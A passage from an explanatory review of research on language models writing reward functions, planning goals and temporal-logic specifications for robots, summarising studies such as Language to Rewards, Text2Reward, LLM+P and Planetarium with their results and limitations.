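The template probably explains much of the improvement. Its sentence about the palm is required, so every completed description has to name a place for the hand. The engineers supplied the knowledge that a hand must approach an object before moving it, and the language model only had to choose the object.

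### Results in simulation

The experiments used two simulated robots, the robot dog and an arm with a human-like hand. The dog has 12 joints, and the arm and hand together have 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The nine tasks for the dog ranged from facing the sunrise to standing on two feet. The eight for the arm included lifting two objects at once, flipping an object over and opening the drawer. Most of the arm's tasks had a measurable standard of success. For instance, a lifted object had to stay above 0.4 metres for one second.

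For each task, the language model generated ten responses, and the controller ran each response 50 times. This helps distinguish problems with the reward from problems with the controller. If one response fails in all 50 runs and another succeeds in all of them, the reward is probably at fault. If the same response sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, the problem lies more with the controller. On most tasks, the controller succeeded almost every time once it had a suitable reward. It was less consistent at standing the robot dog on two feet and setting a banana upright.

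Yu and colleagues report that the system reliably handled 90% of the 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline called Code as Policies. The system did notably better than the alternatives on 11 tasks and about as well on the other six.

The paper also plots a pass rate, the share of tasks a system can solve if it generates a given number of programs for each task and keeps the best one. The pass rate can only rise as the number of programs grows, and achieving it requires finding out which program is best. A user who runs only the first program should expect a lower success rate.

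The original version of the baseline, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), has a language model write programs that call ready-made functions for perception and movement. Its prompts pair example commands with code. The model can then combine the functions in new ways, for instance to move a robot sideways until its camera detects an apple, and choose numbers for vague words such as "faster".

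Yu and colleagues gave their version of the baseline a small set of functions. For the arm, these moved the palm to a position, opened or closed the hand, and looked up the positions of objects and joints. The baseline did well at touching an object, which these functions cover directly, and at making the robot dog sit, which was one of the examples in its prompt. It did poorly on skills that the functions did not cover. In one sample for the faucet, the program moved the hand to the handle, closed the hand, read the faucet's position, and opened the hand again, with no step for turning the handle.

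The 50% figure therefore depends heavily on which functions the researchers supplied. Code as Policies can also do things that the reward template cannot, such as waiting for an event before acting. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a short list of reward terms covered more of these tasks than a short list of movements did.

The conference version of the paper adds an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much they matter. The researchers removed every rule except the one that fixes the output format from the descriptor's prompt, the coder's prompt, or both. The full prompts worked best, and removing the coder's rules did more damage than removing the descriptor's. (The paper's text refers to the coder here as the motion controller, but the controller has no prompt, and the rule mentioned matches one in the coder's prompt.) One likely reason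 the coder's rules matter more is that they forbid invented functions, and a program that calls a nonexistent function cannot run.

It is harder to tell why the descriptor helped, because its prompt also contains facts that the coder's prompt lacks. For the task of standing on two feet, all three published samples from the full system set the torso height to 0.65 metres, the figure in the descriptor's rules, and tilt the torso to 90 degrees. Without the descriptor, one sample put the torso at 0.6 metres but kept it horizontal. Writing out the movement first may well have helped, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the extra information.

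### Correcting the robot in conversation

Yu and colleagues taught the robot dog to moonwalk in four instructions, watching the result of each before giving the next:

1. The user asked the robot to stand upright on its back feet. The code set targets for the torso and all four paws.
2. The user told the system that the front paws did not need to stay at a certain height. The new code dropped those targets.
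3. The user asked for a moonwalk. The code moved the torso backwards at 0.2 metres per second and also swung the back feet backwards, which is ordinary backward walking.
4. The user explained that in a moonwalk the feet swing as if walking forwards, and asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The code changed the speed and reversed the direction of the swing.

The misunderstanding about the feet involved only a minus sign in the code, and the user corrected it without having to read the code. The correction did not guarantee that a robot could perform the movement. The demonstration used an older simulated robot with unrealistically strong motors, according to the notes in Google DeepMind's *language to reward 2023*, the public release of the code, and the robot in the released version cannot moonwalk.

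### The test on a real arm

The researchers also tried the system on a physical robot arm. An image-recognition model found each object in the camera image, depth measurements gave its size and position as a three-dimensional box, and a printed marker showed where the table was. The controller then planned in a simulated copy of the scene.

In simulation, the controller sometimes found fast, dexterous movements that real hardware cannot perform. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote an extra reward term by hand to keep the real arm steady. It penalises gripper and joint speeds above set limits, and it rewards objects moving slowly and at the same speed as the gripper. It also rewards keeping the gripper open when it is far from an object and closed when it is near one.

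The arm picked up an apple in seven of ten attempts and a Rubik's cube in seven of ten, and opened the middle drawer in eight of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The extra term also makes it harder to credit the language model with the result. For "lift the apple", the model's code specified that the gripper should be near the apple and the apple half a metre up, while the engineers supplied the instruction to open the gripper on the way and close it on arrival.

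### What the template cannot express

Engineers have to write a separate template and menu of terms for each robot body. Even for one robot, the language model can use only the terms on the menu. The arm's menu for the simulated tasks has no term for speed, so "open the drawer slowly" and "open the drawer" would lead to the same reward. Yu and colleagues accepted this loss of flexibility because a fixed menu made the system more stable. They thought an important next step was to let models design rewards from scratch.

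The rewards also cannot change over time. "Open the drawer, put the apple in and close it" requires the drawer to be open first and closed later. A single reward with both terms would be $-10(1-q)^2 - 10q^2$, which is highest when the drawer is half open. In the paper's demonstration of this task, the user had to give four separate instructions: open the drawer, put the apple inside, let go of it and move the hand away, and close the drawer. The language model wrote a new reward for each instruction, but the user decided the order and when to move on.

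Much of the same team removed this limit the following year. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) let the language model write several rewards in sequence, with conditions for switching from one to the next. A two-armed robot could then pass an object from one arm to the other in response to a single instruction. They also merged the two prompts into one, and the model wrote its description of the movement as comments between the lines of code. Engineers still had to describe each robot and its available functions, and provide one or two example conversations.

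People without robotics expertise used this version to teach 78 tasks across five robot bodies. Successful sessions took two or three messages on average, and failed ones took five or six. The researchers then trained the language model further on these conversations. This training raised the success rate on tasks it hadn't included by 26.9% and cut the average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9. The users judged success themselves, so the results measure their satisfaction rather than performance against a fixed standard.

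Some movements are hard to describe in words, and Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example. A person may recognise a graceful walk without being able to say how high the feet should rise or how long they should stay in the air, and the template needs a number for each. The researchers suggest that users could show the system a video of the movement they want.

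## What the examples and descriptions in the prompt contribute

To write `set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)`, a language model needs facts from both its prompt and its pretraining, the earlier training on general text. The prompt has to supply the function's name and the convention that 1 means fully open, because engineers invented both for one system. Pretraining provides the facts that drawers slide and that "open" calls for the higher number. The robot dog's westward heading towards the sunset probably came from pretraining too. The prompt also has to include facts that only the user knows, such as how close to a laptop the arm may carry a cup of coffee.

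The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the models' skill at designing rewards to code generation, in-context learning and common sense from pretraining. These all act at once, so separating their effects requires experiments that change the prompt and keep the model fixed.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Researchers explain in-context learning in two main ways. On one account, the model has picked up many tasks in pretraining, and the prompt only indicates which of them the user wants. In the Bayesian version of this account, the probability of an answer $y$ is

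$$P(y\mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(y\mid c,\text{prompt})\,P(c\mid \text{prompt})$$

where $c$ ranges over the tasks the model already knows. An example of a reward program makes "write a reward in this style" a more probable $c$, but the ability to write one comes from pretraining. On the other account, the model learns something from the examples that it did not know before.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much models learn from examples by giving them wrong ones. A typical prompt contained 16 short texts, each followed by a label such as "positive". When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by at most 5 percentage points in nearly all of their 12 set-ups, and the mislabelled examples were still better than none. Scores fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, when the researchers replaced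 the texts with unrelated sentences. Breaking up the pairs of text and label removed nearly all the benefit of the examples. This suggests that the examples mostly showed the models what inputs and answers look like.

That result was for the models of 2022 on classification and multiple-choice questions, and random labels still lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels, so that "positive" stood for "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the true answers. The largest models followed the false labels and scored well below chance, although the GPT-3 models fell only to chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that small models cannot follow flipped labels.

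Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured recognising a familiar task and learning a new pairing of inputs and answers separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Recognition worked without correct labels and did not improve with larger models or more examples, whereas learning improved with both. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

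Both accounts therefore describe something real, and larger models learn more from the examples themselves. This suggests that an example in a reward-writing prompt can show even a weak model the form of an answer. But a convention that contradicts ordinary usage, such as a drawer joint that reads 1 when closed, needs a stronger model or a plain statement in the prompt. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between identifying a familiar routine, combining known relations and teaching an unfamiliar rule. The paper's packing robot can already grasp every part and needs a demonstration only to learn the order in which to pack them.

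A model can also predict well from examples without being able to state the rule behind them, which matters because a reward function is a stated rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule, which were enough to identify it. Each example had seven or eight attributes, at most four of which mattered. The models labelled new cases correctly 67% to 83% of the time, but the rules they wrote were right on only 50% to 63% of the same cases, where guessing would score 50%. On average, the written rules treated about seven attributes as relevant.

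When the researchers named the relevant attributes, the models recovered between 19% and 84% of the rules that joined conditions with "and", up from at most 6%. Naming the attributes did not help with other types of rule. Adding each attribute's permitted values brought recovery close to 100% in many cases, but for "and" and "or" rules the attributes and their values are the entire answer, so the models only had to copy it. When the researchers then added one wrong value to each condition, recovery fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type, often to below 40%, even though the examples contradicted the wrong value. These were open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, well behind the current best, but the result suggests that a mistake in the description can outweigh a hundred correct examples.

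### Letting the language model judge the outcome

If a model predicts better than it explains, its predictions can be used as the reward. Kwon, Xie and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-3 in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). Before training, the user writes a short description or a few examples of the behaviour they want. During training, a hand-written program turns the outcome of each attempt into text, and the language model outputs "yes" (a reward of 1) or "no" (a reward of 0) depending on whether the outcome fits the user's wishes.

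The researchers tested the method on three kinds of game, not on robots. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The simulated users had hidden preferences, such as rejecting any share below 30%. The matrix games were standard two-player puzzles such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prompt only named an aim, such as equality. In DealOrNoDeal, two players negotiate over books, hats and balls, and the user wants their player to adopt a style such as "stubborn".

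The baseline in the matrix games was the same language model with no aim in its prompt. In the other two games, it was a small neural network trained on the same examples.

| Game | What the user supplied | Correct rewards: language model / baseline | Correct behaviour after training: language model / baseline / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 10 examples, or 1 with an explanation | 91% / 67% | 90% / 67% / 100% |
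| Matrix games | Name of the aim | 61% / 19% | 88% / 54% / 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 3 examples with explanations | 90% / 50% | 80% / 33% / 84% |

In the Ultimatum Game, the small network did about as well as the language model when both had ten examples. The language model's advantage came from the prompt with a single example and an explanation, where removing the explanation lowered its accuracy by 32 points. This drop makes sense because someone who rejects $5 out of $50 could be requiring at least 30%, at least 60% or at least $10. In DealOrNoDeal, the network needed hundreds more labelled examples to match the language model.

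In the matrix games, the model had to know from pretraining what each aim meant. It defined three of the four correctly and got Rawlsian fairness, which favours the worst-off player, partly wrong. When the researchers rearranged the payoffs so that the games no longer matched their textbook versions, accuracy fell for most aims. The researchers suspect the model had seen the standard games in its training data.

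The original prompt for the "stubborn" style gave 97% correct rewards. Accuracy averaged 91% when synonyms such as "obstinate" replaced "stubborn", 93% with different example negotiations, and 79% when the explanations were changed or removed. In a pilot, ten people each chose a style and three examples. They rated the resulting player 3.7 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.6 for a player trained on reversed labels.

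Accuracy alone can make a reward look better than it is. For the "versatile" style, which means never repeating a proposal, the small network matched the language model's accuracy by answering "no" 96% of the time. A player trained on those answers hardly ever received a reward and did not learn the style.

This method would be harder to apply to a robot arm. A yes-or-no verdict at the end of an attempt is a sparse reward, and a reaching movement is much harder to describe in a sentence than a split of $50.

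### Clarifying an instruction with a demonstration

A demonstration saves a person from having to describe a movement, but it doesn't show which features of the movement mattered. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curve and says "stay away". They may have curved the path to avoid the laptop, the table or the human. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a method from MIT, uses a language model to interpret the sentence and the movement together.

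The prompt contains the instruction, a description of the scene, the demonstration as a list of positions, and the shortest path between the same two points. The model has to explain the difference between the two paths. If the demonstration detours around a laptop, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop". The model may return several readings if more than one fits. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, an article for MIT by Shipps (2026), gives the example of "stay close" becoming "stay close to the surface of the table".

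A second language model then receives the clarified instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to it. Neither model writes the reward. A separate neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations, with an added penalty for depending on irrelevant numbers:

$$\sum_{j} (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $r$ is the learned reward, and $m_j$ is 1 if the language model marked number $j$ as relevant and 0 otherwise. The state $s^{(j)}$ is the same as $s$ except for random noise in number $j$. If the human's position is irrelevant to "stay away from the laptop", changing it should not change the reward, and training penalizes the network for any difference.

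The researchers compared Masked IRL with a similar network that received the instruction but no such penalty. They measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two movements. With clear instructions in simulation, Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, while the comparison network needed on average 4.7 times as many to reach the same level. The researchers report that Masked IRL improved performance by up to 15%.

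For vague instructions, the language model's suggestions included the intended meaning 76.4% of the time, across six simple preferences. Clarifying the instructions also improved the relevance marks, mostly by removing false ones. Of the numbers marked as relevant, 53% were relevant when the instruction was vague, 71% after clarification, and 79% when the instruction was clear from the start. The model still tended to include too much, as Liu and colleagues also found. Mistakes in the marks are one reason to use a penalty instead of deleting the unmarked numbers. Deletion made learning worse when the language model had chosen the marks, probably because some of the deleted numbers mattered.

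For the test with a physical arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded movements. With marks from the language model, the gap between the chosen movements and the best available was 45% smaller than with the comparison network. The test measures how well the reward ranks movements, but not whether an optimiser could use it to find good new ones. Although the language model needs only one demonstration to clarify a sentence, the reward network still needs hundreds across many preferences.

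### Describing the simulator as code

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, needed no demonstrations. Their system asks GPT-4 to write reward code from an instruction and a description of the simulator, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the result. An engineer who knows the simulator writes the description once, as an outline of a Python program. The outline lists objects, their properties and the available functions, with types and short comments. Two shortened entries look like this:

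```
self.cube_half_size = 0.02   # in meters
check_grasp(obj) -> bool
```

The first line gives a size and its unit. The second gives the model a true-or-false check for whether the gripper is holding an object. Xie and colleagues chose this format because it is compact and because language models are pretrained on a great deal of Python. The system also runs the generated code and returns any error messages to the model, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none.

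Even the zero-shot prompt contains advice on how to write a reward function. According to the prompt, the reward for a manipulation task usually combines the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty on the robot's actions, and rewarding the task in stages can make training more stable. Some of the instructions also include the simulator's test for success, such as the joint reading at which a faucet counts as turned on. So engineers supplied part of the knowledge about reward design here too, but as general advice rather than a fixed list of terms.

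The researchers tested 17 manipulation tasks from two standard collections, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated rewards roughly matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards in learning speed and success rate. On four tasks, they clearly learned faster or succeeded more often. One of these was opening a drawer, for which the instruction already told the robot to use the handle. The comparison was fair because the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for the expert rewards.

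Text2Reward also adapted the prompt from Language to Rewards. The adapted prompt could handle only two of the seven ManiSkill2 tasks, and on those it did about as well as Text2Reward's own prompt without an example. It failed on objects such as a swivel chair, whose shape a single point cannot represent.

For walking and acrobatics, the system had no examples, and there were no expert rewards to compare with. A simulated one-legged robot learned to move forward, flip forwards and flip backwards, with success rates of 99% to 100%. A four-legged one learned to move forward, lie down and wave a leg, with success rates of 94% to 98%. Each rate comes from 100 attempts that the researchers judged by watching videos.

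The instruction "lie down" was ambiguous because the four-legged robot could lie on its front or its back. After watching the trained robot, the user specified which way up the torso should be, and the system wrote a new reward that produced the right pose. Feedback also helped with a harder task, stacking one cube on another. Two rounds raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt for the first reward included an example, and by less when it didn't. The people giving feedback saw only a video and a learning curve, as an ordinary user would, but they were the researchers themselves, and they tested only three samples of each kind. Retraining after each round took between half an hour and ten hours for these tasks.

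### What a worked example adds

In the few-shot version, Text2Reward searches a library of expert rewards for the task with the most similar instruction and adds that task's reward to the prompt as the one example. The library never includes the expert reward for the task at hand. On ManiSkill2, the example usually improved results, by a large margin on two of the harder tasks, but it made them worse for turning a faucet and opening doors.

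Published code for lifting a cube by 20 centimetres illustrates the benefit. The table gives the reward at different moments, leaving out a small penalty on the robot's actions and assuming that the gripper can reach the cube's centre.

| Situation | Code written without an example | Code written with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper 30 cm from the cube | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Gripper at the cube, not holding it | −0.07 | 1.00 |
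| Holding the cube on the table | 0.13 | 2.24 |
| Cube raised 10 cm | 0.17 | 2.54 |
| Cube raised 18 cm | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| Cube raised 20 cm, arm still | 0.19 | 5.00 |

Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote code that added up all the reward terms at every moment, despite the prompt's advice about stages. Lifting accounts for less than a fifth of the increase in reward from the first row to the last. With an example, the code rewards lifting only once the gripper holds the cube and adds a large bonus for finishing, so lifting accounts for more than half of the increase.

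The first program also mistakenly compares the target height with the height of the cube's centre, which starts 2 centimetres above the table. Its reward therefore peaks when the cube has risen 18 centimetres, and a policy that maximised it exactly would stop just short of success. The prompt gave the cube's size, which was enough to avoid this error, but GPT-4 did not use it.

GPT-4 also seems to have copied from its examples, judging by the numbers in these programs. In a second task, Pick Cube, the robot has to move the cube to a given position.

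| Reward | Bonus for success | Bonus for grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, Lift Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert, Pick Cube | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4 with an example, Lift Cube | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4 with an example, Pick Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |

GPT-4's bonuses for each task match the expert's bonuses for the other, and so do several variable names. The two instructions are very similar, so the search almost certainly chose each task's expert reward as the example for the other. Copying is a simpler explanation for the different weights in Pick Cube than the one Xie and colleagues gave, which was that language models can tune such numbers. The copying did no harm here, and the policy for Pick Cube did better than the one trained on the expert's reward, but GPT-4 had not derived the bonuses from the requirements of the new task.

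Copying an example does more damage when the example is less like the new task. For opening a door, the code written without an example included a reward for moving the door, but the code written with one left it out. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the quality and relevance of the examples. The single example in Language to Rewards carries less of this risk because it doesn't resemble any likely request.

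A full description of the interface is often enough when the task is familiar and the user's wishes are clear. Text2Reward, for example, handled the walking robots and the ten Meta-World tasks without examples. Eureka also uses no example rewards and works from the simulator's source code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* replaces the source code with a plain-language description and reports results comparable to Eureka's or better. However, its average candidate reward fails, so the description is enough to produce a good reward among many attempts, but not reliably on the first.

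An example is most useful when it contains something the rest of the prompt lacks, such as a staged structure that the model does not produce by itself or a preference that the user finds easier to show than to define. The prompt should also explain the preference, because Kwon and colleagues found that accuracy fell considerably without explanations. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites work in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model controlled a robot directly. The need for an example of staging may also have been specific to GPT-4 as it was in early 2023, and Xie and colleagues expected that later models might not need one.

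## Producing goals instead of rewards: planning goals and temporal logic

The cube-lifting rewards that GPT-4 wrote for Text2Reward contained weights and bonuses, but a goal needs no such numbers. The language model writes what has to be true, and a search program called a planner finds the steps to make it true. However, someone has to describe the robot's possible actions in advance, and the planner can use only what that description includes.

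### One instruction in three forms

Take the instruction "put the red block on the blue one and never tip the cup". Researchers usually write planning goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts that can hold, called predicates, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal:

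```
(:goal (and (on red blue) (not (tipped cup))))
```

This condition applies only to the final state, so a robot that tips the cup, stands it up again and then stacks the block has met the goal. In 2006, Gerevini and Long proposed PDDL3, which adds constraints on the whole plan, but the language-model studies below use older versions of PDDL.

Temporal logic describes a whole sequence of states. In linear temporal logic (LTL), $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds at some moment ("eventually"), and $\Box p$ means that it holds at every moment ("always"). The instruction becomes

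$$\Diamond\,\text{on}(\text{red},\text{blue})\;\wedge\;\Box\,\neg\,\text{tipped}(\text{cup})$$

This formula rules out tipping the cup, even briefly. But it allows the robot to stack the block and then knock it off, because "eventually" requires only one moment of success. The formula $\Diamond\Box\,\text{on}(\text{red},\text{blue})$ would require the red block to stay on the blue one from some point on.

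A sparse reward for this instruction might give 1 and end the attempt at the first moment when the red block is on the blue one and the cup is upright. Like the planning goal, this reward depends on a single moment, so it misses an earlier tip. To capture "never", the designer can end the attempt with no reward as soon as the cup tips, or add a variable to the state that records whether the cup has ever tipped.

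| What the robot does | Planning goal | LTL formula | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the block, cup upright throughout | Met | Met | Paid |
| Tips the cup, stands it up, then stacks the block | Met | Violated | Paid |
| Stacks the block, then knocks it off, cup upright throughout | Not met | Met | Paid on stacking |
| Leaves everything alone | Not met | Not met | Not paid |

Temporal logic can also express a task that the reward template in Language to Rewards could not handle: opening a drawer, putting an apple in and closing it. The formula $\Diamond(\text{open} \wedge \Diamond(\text{apple in} \wedge \text{closed}))$ requires the drawer to be open at some point and later to be closed with the apple inside.

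A reward is better at expressing degrees and trade-offs. Suppose the robot earns 1 for stacking the block and loses 5 for tipping the cup. If it is sure to stack the block but has a probability $p$ of tipping the cup, the attempt earns $1-5p$ on average, so it is worth making when $p$ is below 20%. The LTL formula counts every tip as a failure and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Some extensions add numbers. PDDL can specify a quantity to minimise, such as distance travelled, and signal temporal logic, which *T3 Planner* (2025) uses for robot navigation, can include deadlines.

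### From the goal to the movement

A classical planner represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action $a$ adds some facts and deletes others, so taking it in state $s$ leads to

$$\gamma(s,a) = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

To stack the red block on the blue one, for instance, the gripper must hold the red block, and the blue one must have nothing on it. The action adds `(on red blue)` and deletes the fact that the blue block is clear. If a green block is on the blue one, the planner finds a four-step plan: lift the green block off, put it down, pick up the red block and stack it on the blue one.

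These steps contain no joint angles or paths, so a learned skill or a motion planner, which searches for a collision-free path, has to turn each step into arm movements. Code as Policies also calls ready-made skills, but its language model chooses their order itself.

The requirement to keep the cup upright can be lost between these levels. If no action in the domain file has `(tipped cup)` among its effects, every plan counts as keeping the cup upright. But the motion planner receives no instruction about the cup, so the arm's elbow may knock it over.

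*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that most classical planners are sound, meaning that any plan they return is correct, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists and they have enough time. Both properties are relative to the written files. The planner checks that the actions lead from the written starting state to the written goal, not that this goal is what the user meant. If the user wants the red block on the blue one but the language model writes `(on blue red)`, the planner returns a correct plan for building the tower upside down. The guarantee also assumes that the domain file describes the actions correctly.

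### Translating the goal alone

In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Text2Reward team, tested versions of GPT-3.5 on writing only the goal. The prompt supplied the domain, the objects, the starting state and, for almost all tasks, one worked example. The test set had 3,000 instructions of 20 types, seven involving coloured blocks and 13 involving household objects. Their strict standard required a goal that a planner could accept, that matched the instruction and that contained no unnecessary conditions.

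| Type of instruction | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Build stacks described block by block | 99% |
| Build stacks given as ordered lists of blocks | 52% |
| Build a stack with a given number of blocks | 57% |
| Build stacks of one colour each | 19% |
| Carry out a fully specified household task | 100% |
| Set the table for two | 100% |
| Put an object in the box with two books | 96% |
| Put an object in the box with three books | 74% |
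| Put an object on the sofa where a boxed book is | 59% |
| Clean up the kitchen | 35% |

GPT-3.5's common sense helped with vague household requests. For "set the table for two", it supplied plates, cups and utensils that the user had not mentioned. The low score for cleaning the kitchen is mostly due to unnecessary conditions, since 90% of those goals passed a looser test. Each of these broad types had only 20 instructions, so the percentages are rough.

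Counting and spatial relations were harder. When an instruction listed blocks from top to bottom, GPT-3.5 put them in the wrong order. It also tended to copy the number of stacks from its example, much as GPT-4 later copied bonuses in Text2Reward. In one comparison, success on 12-block goals rose from 32% with a four-block example to 99% with a 12-block one. On yes-or-no questions about the blocks' starting positions, the model was right only 40% to 60% of the time, about the same as guessing. It probably relied more on the example's pattern than on what the predicates meant.

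GPT-3.5 also rarely objected to impossible requests. When asked to put two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, it invented them. It also wrote a goal that included a sliced plate, although it answered "no" when asked directly whether a plate can be sliced. Even so, translation worked far better than planning. When the same models had to write the plans themselves, they failed at every attempt on most tasks.

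### Writing the whole planning problem

In LLM+P, GPT-4 writes the entire problem file, including the starting state. An expert supplies the domain file and one example description with its problem file. The planner Fast Downward then has 200 seconds to find a plan, which GPT-4 translates into English.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 20 problems in each of seven domains. On average, the planner found a plan for 69% of the problems, while GPT-4, given an example but no planner, wrote a correct plan for 17%. The rates were 100% and 0% for mixing cocktails, and both were 0% for painting floor tiles. Most of LLM+P's failures came from missing facts about the starting state, such as which tiles were next to each other.

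Without the example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one problem file, GPT-4 invented a predicate, `(empty)`, where the domain used `(arm-empty)`, and did not state that the bottom block was on the table. Both mistakes broke conventions that the example would have shown.

The researchers also used LLM+P on a home robot that had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner had the robot carry the bottle along, put it down to throw away the can, and pick it up again, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31.

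### Goals that parse and goals that are right

A solvable problem file may still describe the wrong problem. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier evaluations, including LLM+P's, for treating a file as correct if a planner could solve it. Their benchmark, *Planetarium*, pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct problem files from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles.

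Comparing files is difficult because the same goal can be written in many ways. With only two blocks, for example, `(on red blue)` implies that the blue block is on the table, so adding this fact to the goal doesn't change its meaning. The benchmark's checking program first adds all implied facts. It then represents each file as a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the two graphs match under some renaming of the objects.

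When GPT-4o wrote problem files without examples, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Part of this gap comes from formal errors, since the models often declared object types that the domain files did not define. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error, so the 24.8% understates how often GPT-4o understood the task. The high solvability rate did not reveal either these formal errors or actual misunderstandings of the task.

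Recent models have nearly closed the gap in these domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems per setting, with up to two rounds of automatic feedback and repair. GPT-5.5's final files were correct for 93% of the problems without an example and 98% with one. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% in both settings, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached 27% without an example and 42% with one.

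Scores were much lower on planning problems that involve numbers and durations. Only 7% to 13% of GPT-5.5's files and 22% to 25% of Opus 4.7's matched the reference, although nearly all passed the automatic checks. These figures probably exaggerate the error rate, because the comparison also rejects valid files that express the same problem differently. But most of the descriptions were more formal and complete than ordinary speech, which makes them easier to translate.

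One automatic check used a language model as a critic to compare each file with its description. When people reviewed 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, they agreed with 13. The model had rejected eight faithful files and accepted three unfaithful ones. The parser and planner checks are reliable but cannot detect a wrong goal, and this critic was not a good substitute for asking the user.

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used 90 goals written by their company's employees in their own words. Most of the employees did not know PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the model was supposed to recognise this. Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals, but each still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. Such errors were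 more common before the researchers added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. For the cup, recognising an inexpressible goal matters whenever the domain file has no predicate for tipping.

All these studies give the model a finished domain file. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tests a harder task, in which the model also has to infer the predicates and each action's preconditions and effects. A mistake in these would undermine the planner's guarantee even if the goal were right.

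### Planners and language models as planners

Researchers originally argued for a separate planner partly because language models planned badly. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found none of the models robust. The best models have since caught up with classical planners on at least one demanding test. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks based on a recent planning competition, compared with 234 for the strongest classical planner. GPT-5 did about as well as the planners. Scores fell when meaningless names replaced the ordinary ones in the tasks, though Gemini remained competitive.

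In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), no model tested solved more than 20% of block-stacking problems with 30 blocks when it had to plan by itself. Models handled larger problems when they wrote problem files for a planner instead. Dividing the writing into parts raised one weaker model's accuracy from 30% to 100% on problems with 100 blocks.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 50 tasks in plain language and checked every action against hidden PDDL files. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote the whole plan in advance, but at most 40% when the model acted step by step and one invalid action ended the attempt. The models recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of cases. At least one of the four was a small, older model, so the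 best current models may do better.

A written goal is useful whichever program does the planning, because validation software can simulate a finished plan and check that every action is possible and that the goal holds at the end. Corrêa verified the solutions this way. A robot could require a language model's plan to pass this check before accepting it. Like the planner's guarantee, the check depends on the written goal being right.

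### Translators for temporal logic

Systems that translate English into temporal logic used to need many labelled examples. For *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2019), 120 crowd workers wrote 810 commands, which the researchers expanded to 6,185 by substituting other locations. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) reduced the human labelling to at most 12 annotations.

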